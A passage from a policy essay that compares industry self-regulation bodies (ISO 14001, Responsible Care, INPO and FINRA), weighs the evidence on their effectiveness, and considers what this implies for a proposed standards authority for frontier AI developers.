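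In *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, Potoski and Prakash asked whether certified facilities were better at obeying the law. They studied 3,709 American facilities that were major sources of air pollution, 151 of which were certified by the end of 2001. They counted the months in 2000 and 2001 in which regulators listed each facility as violating air pollution rules.

Well-run facilities might be more likely to seek certificates, so simply comparing certified facilities with others could mislead. Potoski and Prakash estimated each facility's chance of joining from its size, emissions, inspections, compliance record and surroundings. They used that estimate to adjust the comparison for traits they couldn't measure, such as good management, that might lead a facility both to join and to obey the law. They also controlled directly for compliance in 1995 and 1996.

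This method is more reliable if something affects whether a facility joins but not whether it complies. Potoski and Prakash chose the amount of pollution a facility emitted, reasoning that clean air rules mostly governed equipment and procedures rather than quantities. That choice is debatable, because a facility that emits more may also have more equipment to maintain and more rules to break. Potoski and Prakash report that their results did not depend on it.

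The cleanest facilities were the least likely to join. Facilities with mixed compliance records were more likely to join than those that had always or never complied, perhaps because they had the most to gain from a better reputation with regulators.

Potoski and Prakash estimate that certification reduced the time a facility spent in violation by about 25 days a year, or 7 percent of the year. In the averages they report, certified facilities spent 11.4 percent of the time in violation and the rest 12.5 percent, a difference of only about four days a year. Most of the estimated benefit therefore comes from the statistical adjustments, and it would shrink if those were wrong.

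Responsible Care modelled its certification on ISO 14001, but only ISO 14001 appeared to work. This may be partly because the ISO 14001 study measured violations and the Responsible Care study measured emissions. An auditor who checks procedures is well placed to catch a missed inspection or an expired permit, which would count as a violation, but it is less clear why the same audit would reduce emissions that the permit allows. Facilities that adopted ISO 14001 had also chosen to be audited, while Responsible Care imposed audits on companies that had joined years earlier. Potoski and Prakash don't claim that ISO 14001 would have worked if the law behind it had been weaker.

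### Nuclear operators as hostages of each other

After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, American nuclear power companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its founding chairman explained that an event at one plant would affect every other plant, so each company was "a hostage of each other". Rees's *Hostages of Each Other*, the best-known study of how INPO works, takes its title from that remark.

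Roughly every two years, a team of INPO staff and people borrowed from other companies' plants spends about two weeks at each plant. They watch operators and maintenance crews, interview staff and grade the plant from 1 (best) to 5. People who run similar reactors are likely to notice shortcuts that would never appear in written records, and they can take good ideas back to their own plants.

INPO puts pressure on poor performers in several ways:

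- **Comparison before chief executives.** Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power* describes an annual conference with a closed session in which the heads of the companies see a ranking from best to worst. An executive whose plant comes last has to sit among colleagues who know that it endangers their own businesses.
- **Insurance.** The industry's mutual insurer takes INPO's grades into account when it sets premiums. A federal law also makes every reactor operator help to pay for a major accident at any other company's plant, at a possible cost of more than $100 million per reactor.
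- **The regulator.** The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can close a plant. King and Lenox, writing in 2000, reported that INPO had twice shown the NRC its own assessment of a plant, and that the NRC had ordered a shutdown in one of those cases. They quote Rees's description of the agency as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet".

The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania showed how much the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the US nuclear industry's own safety body, depended on the regulator. INPO had criticised the plant for years, but the company had not fixed the problems. In 1987, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission closed the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. Pressure from peers was more effective once the plant had stopped earning money. INPO's president told the company's directors that the plant was an embarrassment to the industry, and the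 company's two top executives soon left.

Rees considers INPO a success, and the industry's record supports him. In the mid-1980s the average American reactor had several emergency shutdowns a year, but by 2000 it had fewer than one. It's hard to say how much of this improvement INPO caused. The NRC tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island, and every American operator belongs to INPO, so researchers can't compare members with non-members.

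INPO has also missed serious problems. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a football-sized hole almost all the way through the lid of the reactor vessel. Neither INPO's inspections nor the NRC's had caught it.

The public can't easily check INPO's work, because its plant evaluations are confidential. Confidentiality probably encourages staff to admit mistakes, but outsiders have to trust INPO and the NRC. The two work closely, and jointly prepared the NRC's *The United States of America Tenth National Report* (2026) for an international treaty on nuclear safety.

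### FINRA and the limits of strong sanctions

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), on which Demis Hassabis modelled his proposed standards body, has much stronger legal powers than INPO. American law requires nearly all brokerage firms that deal with the public to join it, so it has authority over more than 3,000 firms and 600,000 brokers. Brookings' *With AI, we need both competition and safety* (2024) also suggests it as a model for AI, because the industry develops the code of conduct and a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), oversees it.

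FINRA's staff and committees write a proposed rule, and its board approves it. The board must have more public members than industry members. FINRA then sends the proposal to the SEC, which publishes it for comment and decides whether it can take effect. The SEC can also change FINRA's rules on its own initiative.

FINRA's examiners visit the riskiest firms every year and the others at least every four years. If they find a serious violation, FINRA's enforcement staff can bring a case before a panel of one professional hearing officer and, usually, two people from the industry. The panel can fine a firm, suspend it or expel it, and can bar an individual from the business. The accused can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and then to a federal court. In 2021, FINRA imposed its largest penalty up to then, ordering the trading app Robinhood to pay about $70 million in fines and compensation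 for misleading customers and for system failures.

These powers did not prevent two of the largest frauds in American history. Between 2003 and 2005, at least five sources warned FINRA's predecessor that Stanford Financial Group's certificates of deposit might be fraudulent, according to a 2009 report by a committee of FINRA's board. Stanford's $7 billion scheme continued until 2009. Examiners also regularly visited Bernard Madoff's brokerage, but he ran his fraud through an advisory business over which FINRA had no authority. The SEC did have authority over that business and also missed the fraud.

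FINRA also leaves many offenders in the industry. Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru studied about 1.2 million financial advisers for *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (2019), using records that FINRA publishes. About 7 percent had a record of misconduct. Roughly half of advisers lost their jobs after misconduct, but 44 percent of those found another job in the industry within a year. Advisers with a record were five times as likely as the average adviser to offend again. Nobody knows how much worse these numbers would be without FINRA, but customers can look up an adviser's record on its website.

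Strong sanctions can also create legal trouble for a private body. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), a federal appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling a firm under a fast-track procedure before the SEC reviewed the decision. Expulsion would have put the firm out of business, and the court thought it likely that only the government could make such a decision final.

### What the comparison supports

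| | Responsible Care | ISO 14001 | INPO | FINRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entry standard | Adopt the codes | Set up a management system and pass an audit | None, since every American operator belongs | Firms must qualify, and the law makes most of them join |
| Inspection | Self-assessment at first, then outside audits every three years | Outside audit every year | Peers and INPO staff, about every two years | FINRA's examiners, at least every four years |
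| Sanctions | Expulsion, in theory | Loss of the certificate | Ranking, dearer insurance, a word with the regulator | Fines, suspension, expulsion |
| Shared reputation | Strong | Weak, since a certificate sets a facility apart | Very strong | Moderate |
| Government backing | General pollution law | General pollution law | The NRC can close a plant | The SEC approves rules and hears appeals |
| Result | No faster fall in emissions and possibly a rise, but probably fewer accidents | Fewer violations, if the adjustments are right | Much better record, but no comparison group | Many punishments, serious failures, no comparison group |

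Only the studies of Responsible Care and ISO 14001 compare members with non-members, so the evidence that INPO succeeded is weaker than the evidence that Responsible Care failed to reduce pollution. It is also impossible to tell from these four programmes which difference between them mattered most, because they differ in at least five ways.

Responsible Care is the most useful case here because one feature changed while much else stayed the same. Adding outside audits had no detectable effect, so inspection alone is probably not enough, at least when inspectors look at management systems rather than results. Peach Bottom suggests that a shared reputation is probably not enough either. Everyone in the nuclear industry knew that a bad plant threatened them all, but Peach Bottom didn't improve until the government closed it.

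King lists three conditions that successful programmes tend to meet: they can punish members, someone impartial checks compliance, and members have a forum for revising the rules. INPO and FINRA meet all three with help from the state, which can punish companies without the antitrust problems that competitors face when they punish each other. FINRA's failures show that these conditions don't guarantee success, because an inspector with the power to act can still ignore a warning.

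### Where frontier AI differs

There are far fewer frontier developers than chemical companies or brokers, which should make it easier to inspect them all and harder for a careless one to hide. King and Lenox thought INPO benefited from having few members. But most of INPO's members also sold electricity at regulated prices in their own territories, so they lost nothing by teaching each other to run a reactor safely, whereas AI developers compete for the same customers and staff. A small body would also find it harder to expel a member, particularly one of its founders.

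The pace of change in AI is another problem. An American reactor may run for sixty years, so what INPO's inspectors learn on one visit is still useful on the next, two years later. An AI developer can release several new models in that time. Responsible Care took 18 years to get from its first codes to a full round of outside audits. An AI standards body that moved at that speed would mostly check models that were no longer in use.

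The most serious difference may be that AI companies' conduct is harder to measure. King and Lenox could test the chemical industry's claims because the law made every large factory report its emissions, in pounds, whether or not it belonged to the programme. They warned that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries. AI is one of these, since researchers' compliance scores so far mostly measure what companies publish. The incident reports that some American states now require could eventually supply some of the missing data, if the states release enough detail and developers notice their own accidents.

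Without such data, a standard for frontier AI could, like Responsible Care, restore the industry's reputation without making its products safer. The AI incidents of 2026 gave developers the same kind of motive that Bhopal gave chemical companies. The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI would also begin without a regulator supervising it, as Responsible Care did.

The NRC and the SEC have authority over every American reactor operator and broker, but no American agency can inspect a developer in China. After the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, nuclear operators from both sides of the Cold War partly solved this problem by founding the World Association of Nuclear Operators in 1989. It sends teams of peers to plants worldwide, including China's. It can't close a plant, but its work shows that political rivals can accept one another's inspectors. Nuclear operators had less to lose than AI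 developers would, because a French reactor doesn't take customers from a Chinese one.
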